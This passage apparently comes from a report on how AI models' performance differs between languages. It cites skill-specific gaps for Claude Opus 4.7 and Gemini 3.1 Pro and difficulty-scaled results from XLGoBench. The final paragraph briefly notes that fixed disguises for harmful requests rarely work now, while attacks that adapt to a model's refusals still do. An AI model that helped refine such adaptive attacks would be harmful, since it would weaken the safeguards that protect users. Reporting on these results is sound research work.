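Some of the remaining gaps are confined to particular skills. Caciolai and colleagues found that when a task changed partway through and the agent had to adapt, Claude Opus 4.7 scored only 2.6 points lower in other languages than in English, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 2.3 points lower. When the instructions were ambiguous, the gaps were 11.9 and 14.0 points.

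A gap between languages that closes on one test can reopen on a harder one. *XLGoBench* (2026) uses problems with adjustable difficulty. Models scored nearly 100 percent in every language on easy problems, but gaps appeared at intermediate difficulty and were largest in Tamil and Telugu. Translating the worst-performing versions back into English gave no sign that bad translation was the cause. As models improve, the gap vanishes on more tasks, and users will probably notice it mainly on the harder tasks they start to attempt.

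The optimistic view therefore holds for the leading models on everyday reading, reasoning and translation in languages with a fair amount of text. It also holds for simple image prompts in English and for fixed disguises for harmful requests, which now rarely work. It holds less well for small open models, for facts that a model learned in another script, and for languages with so little text that hardly any more can be collected. It doesn't hold for attacks that adapt to a model's refusals, because the attacker can improve along with the model.
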